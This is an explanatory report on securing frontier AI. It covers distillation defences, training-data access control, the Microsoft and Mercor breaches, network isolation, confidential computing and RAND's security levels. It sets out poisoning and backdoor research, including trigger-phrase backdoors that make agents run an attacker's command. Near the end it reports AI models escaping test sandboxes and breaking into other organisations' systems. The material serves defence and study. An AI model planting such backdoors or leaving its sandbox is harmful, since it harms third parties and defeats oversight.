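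Anthropic reported on 12 October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that its new methods had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that distillers now get 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*. The company considered the safeguards about as robust as those that stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons.

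### What do these figures prove?

Anthropic calls its figure "early evidence", and the range is wide. A 90% cut to a campaign of 28.8 million interactions would leave 2.88 million, and a 99% cut would leave 288,000. Even the lower number is nearly twice what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. How much a rival could gain from 288,000 interactions depends on what the student model still has to learn.

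Anthropic can also measure only the distillation it detects. If some distillers moved to accounts that look innocent, the measured amount would fall by more than the actual amount. They might equally have switched to another company's models, which would protect Anthropic's models but wouldn't stop the rival from copying.

The main figures from both companies mainly concern reasoning, but a distiller can still train a student model on final answers and summaries. OpenAI's experiment suggests that such a student would be worse than one trained on the full reasoning, but not that it would learn nothing. In programming, the final answer is a complete piece of work, so 10,000 correct programs are useful training data even if the distiller never sees how the teacher model planned them.

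OpenAI's 0.2% comes from a test with a fixed set of attacks, so it is good for comparing one model with the next, but it doesn't capture how real distillers change their approach after each failure. Anthropic's 90 to 99% comes from real campaigns, so it includes some of that adaptation, but only up to October. Neither figure measures how good the rival's next model turns out to be, which matters most to the company being copied.

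These defences also cannot recover data that has already been taken. A laboratory that collected millions of exchanges in 2025 can keep training new student models on them, although the data becomes less useful as better teacher models appear. The MiniMax operators switched quickly to Anthropic's new model, which suggests that distillers care a good deal about having the latest one.

### Spoiling the answers

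The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful to them. Researchers have been working on a broader version of this idea, in which the model writes all its reasoning in a form that people can follow but student models learn little from.

Antidistillation sampling, a leading defence against copying, changes how the model picks each token. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested its effect on a model's reasoning on 2,470 mathematics problems and reports that 59.5% of the altered texts had degenerated, compared with 1.0% of the originals. About half ended in a loop, with the model repeating itself until it reached the length limit. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. These results apply to one setting of the method and a limit of 2,048 tokens per text, which is short for hard problems. A milder setting would presumably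 do less damage and give less protection.

Counting correct answers can miss part of the harm. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes models that still reached the right answer but switched to another language halfway through an English problem. That text would be harder for a student model to learn from, and the working would be harder for a customer to check.

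A second defence tested in *Hiding in Plain Sight* mostly avoids this damage by letting the model finish normally and then deleting important steps from its reasoning. Only 0.7% of those texts had degenerated, but a reader who needs the missing steps is still worse off.

Altering responses only for suspected distillers, as the agencies suggest, spares most customers but is worse than a block for those wrongly suspected. A blocked customer sees an error and can complain, while one who receives a subtly worse answer may put it into a product without learning that anything was wrong. The agencies also say that distillers run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so they may be the most likely to notice the altered responses.

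### What honest customers pay

Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Even at that low rate, they could block more requests from honest customers than from distillers, because distillation is rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a distiller, and the classifiers block all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest. Out of a million requests, they would block 100 from distillers and about 1,000 from honest customers.

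Wrongful blocks would affect AI agents more than people. If a task takes 50 requests and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 5% of tasks will be blocked at least once. In practice, the errors will probably be concentrated, so that most customers may never be wrongly blocked, while a few may be blocked repeatedly because their work resembles distillation, such as companies that test models or generate training examples for permitted purposes.

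Radar Digital reports that a customer may also have to pay for a request that Anthropic blocks, even though the model returned nothing. The charge is trivial for a short question. A request with 200,000 tokens of program code would cost $1.60 at Fable 5.2's price if Anthropic bills the full input, and the customer would pay again for each automatic retry. The charge makes repeated probing more expensive for a distiller, but an honest customer can avoid it only by guessing what set off the classifier.

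OpenAI's new rule may require changes to software that worked before. Developers often trim or correct the earlier part of a long conversation to save input tokens. Under the rule, editing an earlier message makes the endpoint drop the reasoning that came after it, so the model has to work without that reasoning or redo it at the customer's expense.

O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for those tokens, and that the reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Without it, a faulty agent may run for longer before anybody notices, and may delete something important. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always a reliable record of what the model is doing. The provider can still monitor the reasoning but, unlike the customer, doesn't know what the agent was supposed to do.

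Banning accounts that copy a model also loses the provider some revenue. At 4 cents an answer, the 28.8 million interactions that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have brought in about $1.2 million. Some of the accounts probably paid much less, and heavy users of flat-price subscriptions can cost a provider more than they pay, so banning them may even save money. Losing honest customers would hurt more. Students, security researchers and start-ups subject to the tighter checks may have little paperwork to prove who they are, and any of them can switch to a competitor that asks for less.

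## How is training data kept from theft and tampering?

Companies distill rivals' models to get training data. The data a laboratory has collected itself is also worth stealing to train other models, and some attackers would rather alter it than steal it.

Anyone who can read training data can leak it, and the data might include patients' records, books that a publisher licensed for a single use, or examples that reveal how a laboratory teaches its models a particular skill. Someone with write access can poison the data by planting examples that alter how the next model behaves. The victim may not notice, because no data goes missing.

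Reading training data and changing it call for different permissions. Suppose a company is adapting a model with 200,000 medical questions and answers written by paid experts. Dozens of employees may need to know what the data looks like, but for most of them a sample of 1,000 records with the names masked is enough. If one of them leaks the sample, 99.5% of the records are still safe. Hardly anyone needs to change the training set. The company can therefore share samples fairly freely while letting very few people make changes. It also has to limit how many samples each person draws, because 200 different samples could add up to the whole set.

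Programs, like people, should have only the access they need. In a draft on securing AI systems, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, applies this rule, called least privilege, to "users, services, models, and pipelines". A pipeline is a chain of programs that cleans data and passes it on. It may rewrite every record overnight with nobody watching, so an attacker who controls it can do more damage than one who controls a typical employee's account.

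### How few poisoned documents are enough?

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a certain percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would require 260 million poisoned tokens, and larger models would require more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

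The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, as is usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, because the model works normally until the trigger appears.

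A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect it.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. They taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. How often the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

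The team chose gibberish, a mild form of harm, partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their smaller experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed.

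Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive post-training. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

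That took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger that the attacker has to plant, the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. It suggests that 250 documents may be enough for a crude backdoor but far too few for a reliable, harmful one that survives post-training. However, a 1.4% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of users.

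The share of a company's data that a person can change is a poor guide to the danger of giving them write access. If the number of documents matters instead, an employee who can edit only one folder in 10,000 may be able to change enough of them to do harm, though the old assumption treated that employee as nearly harmless. A contractor who writes 50 examples a day would produce 250 in a five-day week, although nobody has shown that 250 is also the threshold for fine-tuning.

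Spot checks work much better on small sets. If 250 of the 200,000 medical examples are poisoned, reviewers who read 1,000 at random have a 71% chance of seeing at least one, though they would also have to recognise it. If 250 documents are poisoned in a set of 260 billion tokens, and documents average 1,000 tokens, reading 1,000 of them gives reviewers about a 0.1% chance.

### A dataset from collection to deletion

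The fullest official advice is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which six agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued in May of that year, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries expanded an earlier guide to AI supply chains. NIST is preparing detailed controls that will cover training data, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* was still in development in October 2026, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027.

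Under this advice, the company with the medical data might set its permissions as follows.

| Stage | Who or what can read | Who or what can write | What reveals a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The supplier sees its own files; the buying team sees all | The supplier can add files but not replace them | A signed hash of each file on arrival |
| Quarantine | Scanning programs and a few reviewers | Nobody; reviewers can only accept or reject | Comparison with the arrival hash |
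| Checking | The data team; other staff see a masked sample | A cleaning program and a few editors, who save every change as a new version | A log entry signed by whoever made the change |
| Training | The training program | Nobody | A check of the signature before each run |
| Deletion | Nobody, once it is complete | Two administrators acting together | A record of what they erased and when |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If somebody changes one digit of a drug dose in the file, the hash changes completely. An intruder who can replace both the file and the stored hash could still hide the change, so the company also signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can make a new one, so the company has to keep the key where people who edit the data can't reach it.

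Protection starts with the choice of supplier. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) urges developers to "Know Your Supplier", and RAND recommends vetting data vendors rigorously. The NSA guidance suggests asking a vendor to certify that its data contains nothing known to be compromised. A certificate lets the buyer hold the vendor responsible, but an honest vendor can sign one without knowing that a contractor has planted examples in the data.

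NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of the expanded guide, recommends holding outside data on dedicated, isolated machines and scanning it there for malicious content and signs of poisoning before moving it to the company's own systems. If a file contains malicious software, the damage is confined to those machines. The scan is much less reliable at finding poisoned data, because a poisoned medical answer can look like any other.

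Editors correct mistakes and remove duplicates while checking the data. Under the NSA guidance, whoever makes a lasting change should sign it and add it as a new entry to a ledger whose existing entries can't be changed. If the ledger lists 3,000 corrections but 3,250 records differ from their arrival copies, someone made 250 changes without recording them, and investigators can use the hashes to find which records to examine. If a fault appears only after the model is in use, they can trace the relevant records back to whoever supplied or edited them.

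The approved set then becomes a read-only copy for training. Before each run, the program checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the guidance is to abort the run and audit the whole database. The company also has to control who can start or modify a training run, as RAND recommends, because an engineer who can point the program at a different folder can change what the model trains on without touching the protected copy. For a sensitive run, the company can require a second person's approval, as Anthropic does for access to weights.

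Hashes and signatures prove only that the data hasn't changed since someone hashed or signed it. NCSC-NZ warns that these checks miss changes made before the source published the data. A poisoned example that gets through quarantine undetected receives a valid signature, and the system then protects it from alteration like the rest of the data.

When the company no longer needs the data, it erases the drives before reusing or discarding them. If the data is encrypted, destroying the key makes every copy that depends on it unreadable. However, deletion conflicts with two other protections. The NSA guidance acknowledges that old material may have to be removed even from a ledger meant only for additions. RAND recommends backups that nobody can alter, but these may keep a patient's record long after the company has promised to remove it.

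A model keeps what it learned from its training files even after they are deleted. According to NCSC-NZ, attackers may be able to extract pieces of the training data from a finished model, or find out whether the data included a particular record. A company that restricts a set of patient records but lets everybody query a model trained on them may still be exposing those records. The NSA guidance therefore advises giving a system's output the same classification as its input. Masking names before training also helps, because it keeps the model from learning them and later revealing them.

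### Why access control cannot clean the public web

A company can control who writes to its own storage, but not who writes to the millions of websites its training data may come from. The owners of those sites decide that, and many let anyone post a comment.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then inserted test comments into copies of such pages, without posting anything on the real sites, and ran the copies through the usual software. The program that extracts text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page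 succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. That is a lot of work for a person, but Graf and colleagues consider it feasible with automated posting. The same method ruled out adverts as another route. Text that ad networks place on web pages almost never reached the training data, because the extraction program doesn't pick it up.

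The NSA guidance separates web data into types, and hashes help with only some of them. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a site's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put different pictures at the listed addresses. The agencies say an attacker can often buy control of a useful share of such a dataset for $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, a developer can discard any picture that has changed, but this also removes pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing.

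Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule, so a vandal can time an edit to be copied before volunteers correct it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Copying pages in random order, or holding back recent edits for review, would make such edits harder to time.

Ordinary web pages have no trusted original to compare with, because they change often for legitimate reasons and nobody has signed an earlier version. The agencies suggest trusting a claim or caption only if it appears on many separate sites. This would stop an attacker who controls a few web addresses, but it would do less against the mass commenting that Graf and colleagues describe, which puts the same message on many sites at once.

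Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. It adds that getting any text into the training set was always harder for an attacker than getting enough of it in. Hu and colleagues are less optimistic about inspection. Their most effective poison read like ordinary documents, and because an attack needs so few such documents, a filter has to catch nearly all of them.

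The two 2026 experiments also had different results for larger models. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived post-training better as models grew. Graf and colleagues planted opinions that favoured one company over a competitor, and found that post-training removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept under 15%. The results may differ because a preference behaves differently from a fixed command. All of these models are tiny compared with current frontier models, so neither trend is a safe guide to how frontier models would behave.

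Evidence of real attacks is limited. NCSC-NZ's guide claims that hostile actors are already poisoning training data and that surveys have found victims, but its case study names none of them.

The NSA guidance advises organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it for now. A hospital that adapts a model with its own records can follow that advice, though the original model was probably trained on web data. Frontier laboratories need more text than trusted sources provide, so they can't follow it. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what a finished agent can do. An agent without permission to run downloaded programs can't carry out a planted command to run one, wherever it learned the command.

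### Microsoft's over-broad link

One careless permission can expose data to both reading and writing. Microsoft's AI researchers published a link on GitHub to share image recognition material with other researchers. According to iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed*, the link's creator gave it access to the entire storage account. The link stayed open from July 2020 until 2023.

The account also held 38 terabytes of private data. This included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* by Wiz, the cloud security company that discovered the mistake. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

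The link also allowed visitors to overwrite and delete files, according to a summary of Wiz's findings on the site Best of AI. The Stack pointed out that an attacker could have put malicious code into the models Microsoft was offering. Other researchers would then have downloaded it from a source they trusted.

Least privilege would have prevented all of this. Microsoft's storage service lets the creator of a link restrict it to particular files, and a read-only link to just the published files would have protected both the private data and the models. Keeping the public files in a separate account would have protected the backups even with an overly permissive link, but visitors could still have overwritten the models.

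A cap on outgoing data would have been a poor substitute. Even at one megabit per second, a visitor could have copied a list of passwords in less than a second and almost 12 terabytes in three years. An expiry date would have helped more, because a link that stopped working after a week would have exposed the data for only that week.

### The breach at Mercor

A laboratory that protects its own storage perfectly can still lose data through a supplier. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that criminals had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials from companies that installed the program, and Mercor said it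 was "one of thousands" affected.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March 2026 and downloaded data. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken about four terabytes. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks, the gang said this included 939 gigabytes of program code, a 211-gigabyte database of users, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The center added that the intruder reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network.

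Mercor hasn't confirmed those amounts. After an investigation with outside specialists, Mercor (2026) said in June that the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. Mercor shared detailed findings with each customer privately, so outsiders can't check how much the laboratories lost.

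Meta paused its work with Mercor in response to the incident, a spokesman confirmed in a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor said in its June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months, but it didn't name them.

If the account of the stolen network credential is right, tighter limits on what that credential could open would probably have reduced the damage most. Being on Mercor's network should not be enough to reach its code, user database and interviews. Each could have required a separate permission that lasted only as long as a task. The customers' own platforms had a similar protection, since somebody who broke into Mercor still had no login for them.

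A limit on outbound traffic would have helped protect the largest files. Taking four terabytes in seven days requires an average of about 53 megabits per second. A cap of 10 megabits per second would have limited the loss to roughly 750 gigabytes, though that is still enough to include the whole user database.

Mercor might also have avoided the malicious code by treating new software like outside data. LiteLLM's users could have quarantined each new version for a few days, and the bad versions disappeared within hours of their discovery. But a quarantine would also delay urgent security fixes by a few days. Mercor says it has since audited the outside software it depends on, tightened its network controls and begun replacing its credentials regularly.

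### What the restrictions cost

Restricted data is harder to debug. Suppose the medical model recommends a wrong dose because of an error in 40 of its 200,000 training examples. An engineer who can see only a random sample of 1,000 examples has an 18% chance of seeing any of the 40. To search the rest, she has to request wider access or send a search program to run where the data is stored and wait for the results. Once she finds the errors, an editor has to make a new version and somebody has to check and sign it, because she can't edit the training copy.

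Masking can hide the problem she is looking for. If the error affects only elderly patients, a sample without ages won't reveal it. Differential privacy is a stronger protection that adds calculated noise so that no single record has much influence. It can make the model less accurate, as the NSA guidance acknowledges.

Keeping separate versions also takes up space. A company that keeps quarantined, cleaned, training and backup copies of a 10-terabyte dataset needs 40 terabytes of storage, plus room for any later revisions. Each copy is also another target for thieves. For a few gigabytes of medical answers, storage costs almost nothing, and the staff time spent on approvals matters far more.

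For the most sensitive data, RAND recommends restricting entry to the rooms where people can access it. Employees then can't work on the data from home, and a specialist in another city has to travel to use it. A remote enclave is less disruptive because the specialist can view the data on her own screen while it stays on the company's servers, with copying and downloading disabled. She can still photograph the screen, which could expose a patient's record but would capture little of a multi-terabyte dataset. She also can't use her own software unless the company installs it inside the enclave.

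Contractors are the hardest people to restrict, because the company pays them to write training data. The company can let each contractor add examples without seeing or changing anyone else's, and have a second expert check some of them. If checking an example takes half as long as writing it, checking every example adds 50% to the labour. Checking a tenth adds only 5%, but leaves most of the examples planted by a malicious contractor unread.

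Monitoring contractors' computers might catch somebody copying a dataset, but the recordings are also sensitive data that the company has to protect. Lawsuits against Mercor allege, among other things, that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

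## How far can a model be cut off from the network?

A company whose contractors reach its training data over a network has to check and monitor each connection. It can avoid some of that work by removing connections, because a stolen password is useless on a machine the thief can't reach. Isolation can be mild, with the model's servers behind a checkpoint on the public internet, or so strict that data enters and leaves the building only on a hand-carried disk.

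| Arrangement | What still gets through | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint behind a gateway | Requests from anywhere with a valid key | Very little |
| Private endpoint | Requests from anything on the customer's own network | Working from home, using outside software services |
| Separate segments, outgoing traffic denied by default | Listed connections | Installing software, starting a new service |
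| Dedicated enclave for weights | Prompts, answers, approved updates | Urgent repairs, research that reads the weights |
| Confidential computing | Whatever the approved program accepts or sends | Debugging, frequent software changes |
| Air gap | People and disks | Nearly all maintenance; serving customers becomes impossible |

The order is rough because confidential computing keeps out the people who run the machine, while the other arrangements mainly keep out people elsewhere on the network. A laboratory can also use several of these arrangements at once.

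### Public and private endpoints

A gateway is a server that receives every request from the internet. It checks the caller's key and quota, then forwards the request over an internal network to the machines that run the model. Customers never connect to those machines directly, so an outsider has fewer chances to exploit a flaw in them. But anyone can send data to the gateway, and an attacker who breaks into it can reach every system it has access to. Many companies use LiteLLM, the program whose malicious version reached Mercor, as their gateway.

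Companies that use a model through a cloud provider can often get a private endpoint, an address that works only inside their own private network. Creating one doesn't always close the public endpoint, where a stolen API key would still work. Once an administrator closes the public endpoint, a thief who copies the key can't use it from home or sell it to a transfer station. Prompts sent through the private endpoint also avoid the public internet, though the provider still receives them.

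Anything inside the private network can use the private endpoint, including a laptop with malware on it. Employees at home have to connect to the company network first, and an outside service the company pays to summarise its calls can't reach the model unless somebody makes an exception. A private endpoint controls only who can call the model, so a hacked program on the same network can still send data out.

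### Denying outgoing traffic by default

Many networks let a computer connect to any outside address unless a rule forbids it. A stricter network blocks all outgoing connections except those a rule allows. A company can also divide its network into segments, with similar rules for connections between them. In an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an intruder on one machine can try to connect to the other 999. If the company splits the network into 20 segments of 50 machines, the intruder can reach the other 49 machines in the same segment, plus whatever the rules between segments allow.

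Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, so an intruder who finds an open route to a service still has to impersonate a program that the service recognises.

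Under this restriction, researchers can't simply download a new software package. Somebody has to allow the download site or run an internal server that fetches packages and passes them on. That server needs a connection on each side of the boundary, and in 2026 OpenAI's models got out through such a server. Lists of allowed connections also tend to grow, because a missing entry stops somebody's work the same day, while an unnecessary one may cause no visible trouble for years.

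### A separate enclave for the weights

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes a weight enclave, a small network segment for the weights and the machines that run them. The enclave has to let prompts and software updates in and answers out. Updates are riskier than prompts because they bring new code onto machines that can read the weights.

RAND calls for parts of this arrangement starting at SL3. It says that weights and the data that protects them should be kept on dedicated devices, and that any code that handles the weights should allow only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". On this view, an attacker with enough time will find a flaw in whatever code the laboratory exposes, so the laboratory should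 expose less code.

An enclave works only if there are no copies of the model outside it. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft standard, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. She expected laboratories to move towards keeping them only in data centres. This is less convenient for engineers. If the model starts giving bad answers, they can't copy it to their own machines to find out why, and their usual diagnostic tools may not be on the enclave's approved list.

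### How confidential computing releases a key

A laboratory that rents its computers depends on another company's staff to run the enclave's machines. With confidential computing, those staff can keep a machine running but should not be able to read the weights in its memory. The laboratory gives the machine the key to the weights only after the hardware has proved what software it is running. This exchange typically has five steps.

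1. The laboratory encrypts the weights before it sends them to the data centre, and keeps the key on a separate server that it controls.
2. As a machine in the data centre starts up, its processor records a hash of the software it loads.
3. The laboratory's key server sends the machine a random number. The processor puts this number, the hashes and a newly created public key into a report. It signs the report with a secret key tied to the chip, which the manufacturer vouches for.
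4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording of an old one.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report. Only the protected part of that machine can decrypt it and unlock the weights.

Engineers call this exchange remote attestation. If a technician has changed one line of the program, the hash no longer matches and the machine doesn't get the key. The graphics chips that do most of the model's calculations produce their own reports, so the key server has to check those too.

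Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is safe. Software with a flaw that leaks the weights will receive the key if its hash is on the approved list. Confidential computing also doesn't limit where an approved program can send data, so the laboratory still needs the enclave around it. Anyone who can edit the list can approve a program that copies the weights, so it makes sense to require a second person's approval for changes to the list.

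RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

The slowdown now looks modest. Chrapek and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the loss was smaller when the chips handled more or longer requests together. A service that needs 10,000 chips would need about 420 to 870 more to make up for this. The team tested models much smaller than today's frontier models. Frontier models run across many chips, and the traffic between those chips also has to be protected, so the slowdown at a frontier laboratory could differ.

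Debugging may be a bigger burden. Engineers often diagnose a crash by examining the machine's memory, but the hardware prevents this. Every software update also changes the hash, so a team that updates its servers daily has to approve a new version every day. If it forgets, machines that restart can't load the model.

Physical attacks are the best-known weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch the data passing between a server's processor and its memory chips. On Intel machines, they recovered the secret keys that sign the processor's reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report and receive the key to the weights on an unprotected machine. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys from software running inside the protected area,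 but not the key that signs the reports. They also showed that the attack undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the processor's protections.

TEE.fail requires physical access to a machine and control of its software, so it does not help a remote attacker. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections. But a cloud company's staff may have both kinds of access, and confidential computing is supposed to keep them out. The result supports the LessWrong critic who doubted that Anthropic's weights were safe from its cloud partners, although the team attacked Intel's and AMD's protections, not the Amazon server design discussed in that argument. Data centers still need guards, locked racks and inspections.

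### What RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5

RAND includes confidential computing at SL4 "when available", along with much stricter isolation of the stored weights. SL5 keeps everything in SL4 and adds to it.

| | SL4 | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Isolated weight storage, reduced communication, a hardware limit on output | A completely isolated network, except for production use; most communication disabled in hardware |
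| Hardware | Specialised hardware for every external connection | Formal verification of key components |
| Stray signals | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that read electronic emissions | Added noise and time delays; constant time to produce answers |
| People | More guards, a log of all access, no devices near the machines | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections |
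| Keys | Strong random passwords and keys | No way to recover a lost key |
| Independent layers of security | Four | Eight |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component's design does what its specification requires. The noise and delays help hide a machine's power use and timing, which can reveal something about the calculation inside it. Both protections can be expensive. If every answer has to take the same time, a one-word reply may take as long as a difficult one. The rule about keys removes back doors that a thief might use to recover a key, but a laboratory that loses its only key also loses that copy of the model.

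The number of layers matters because a state agency may know of flaws that nobody else has found. Suppose such an agency has a 20% chance of getting through any one layer, and getting through one doesn't help with the next. It then has a 0.16% chance of getting through four layers and about a 1 in 390,000 chance of getting through eight. Real layers are seldom that independent. If one administrator can change the settings of four layers, an attacker who takes over her account can get through all four.

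RAND also wants security to take priority over keeping an SL5 system running. For example, staff would be barred from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical production fault. A company with paying customers could stay offline for hours while staff look for the problem using only the tools already inside.

### Why a model with customers can't be air-gapped

An air gap removes every outside connection, but people still go in and out of the room. Someone can carry out two terabytes on a disk in a pocket, while theft over a slow link can take months. RAND therefore combines the isolated network at SL5 with rules strict enough to stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

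A laboratory could do some research with an air-gapped model. Staff would bring in a disk of test questions, run them and take out the scores after an inspection. A public service can't work this way, because a customer's question has to come in from outside and the answer has to go back within seconds. Hardware that lets data through in only one direction doesn't solve the problem, since the service needs both. The two-way connection is hard to defend because customers choose what goes in and, as the research on hidden data in answers showed, a thief might hide pieces of the weights in what comes out.

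RAND assumes that frontier models need to be highly available online, so it exempts production copies from the isolated network. This is a serious weakness because a thief needs only one copy. An air-gapped vault protects a laboratory's archived copy, but it cannot keep the model secret if the laboratory also serves the model from 20 data centres. An air gap is much more useful for a model that the laboratory has not released or connected to anything else.

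RAND recommended developing a device to close this gap. Banks and other companies already keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a key to sign or decrypt data without releasing the key. A similar device for AI would accept a prompt and return an answer while the weights stayed inside. But a key is only a few hundred or a few thousand bits long, while a frontier model takes up terabytes and needs many powerful chips, so the device might have to be the size of a room.

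### Progress towards SL5 since 2024

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It didn't believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its list of security measures left out those that needed new research or might never work, but several that it included still had to be developed. RAND expected that some of this work could take years and would probably need help from national security agencies.

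By May 2025, the SL5 Task Force had about 40 members from across the industry. In *Security*, Thiergart said the task force aimed to make SL5 an option for US laboratories within three years, preferably sooner. She thought the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years and that the field was probably already about three years late.

Thiergart argued that laboratories couldn't simply copy the way governments protect secrets. US security clearances take too long, and many of the laboratories' technical staff are not US citizens. Extreme compartmentalisation would slow research too much, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Her main technical recommendation was to make the systems radically simpler, because each additional component gives an attacker another target.

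The task force's most visible result is the preliminary draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in 2026. It specifies features for data-centre designers to build, such as the weight enclaves. But a draft is a long way from a working SL5 data centre, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier companies at broadly SL3 in the same year.

Thiergart asked in her talk whether a laboratory could keep running its model for users at SL5 at all, or whether it would have to close everything. The draft does not answer this question because it mainly covers networks without public customers.

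### Anthropic's test environments

Isolation also has to stop AI models from getting out. Before releasing a model, laboratories test whether it can break into computers, usually with its cybersecurity safeguards off to see its full ability. They run the test in a sandbox, a closed environment where the model can run programs and attack imitation targets. In 2026, models from two laboratories reached the internet from sandboxes and broke into other organisations' systems.

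Anthropic has disclosed four such cases. Irregular, an outside partner, supplied all the environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open, so the models didn't have to break through any barrier to get out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open until July.

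The tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or its customers' data. That part of the isolation held, but the environment was not isolated from third parties.

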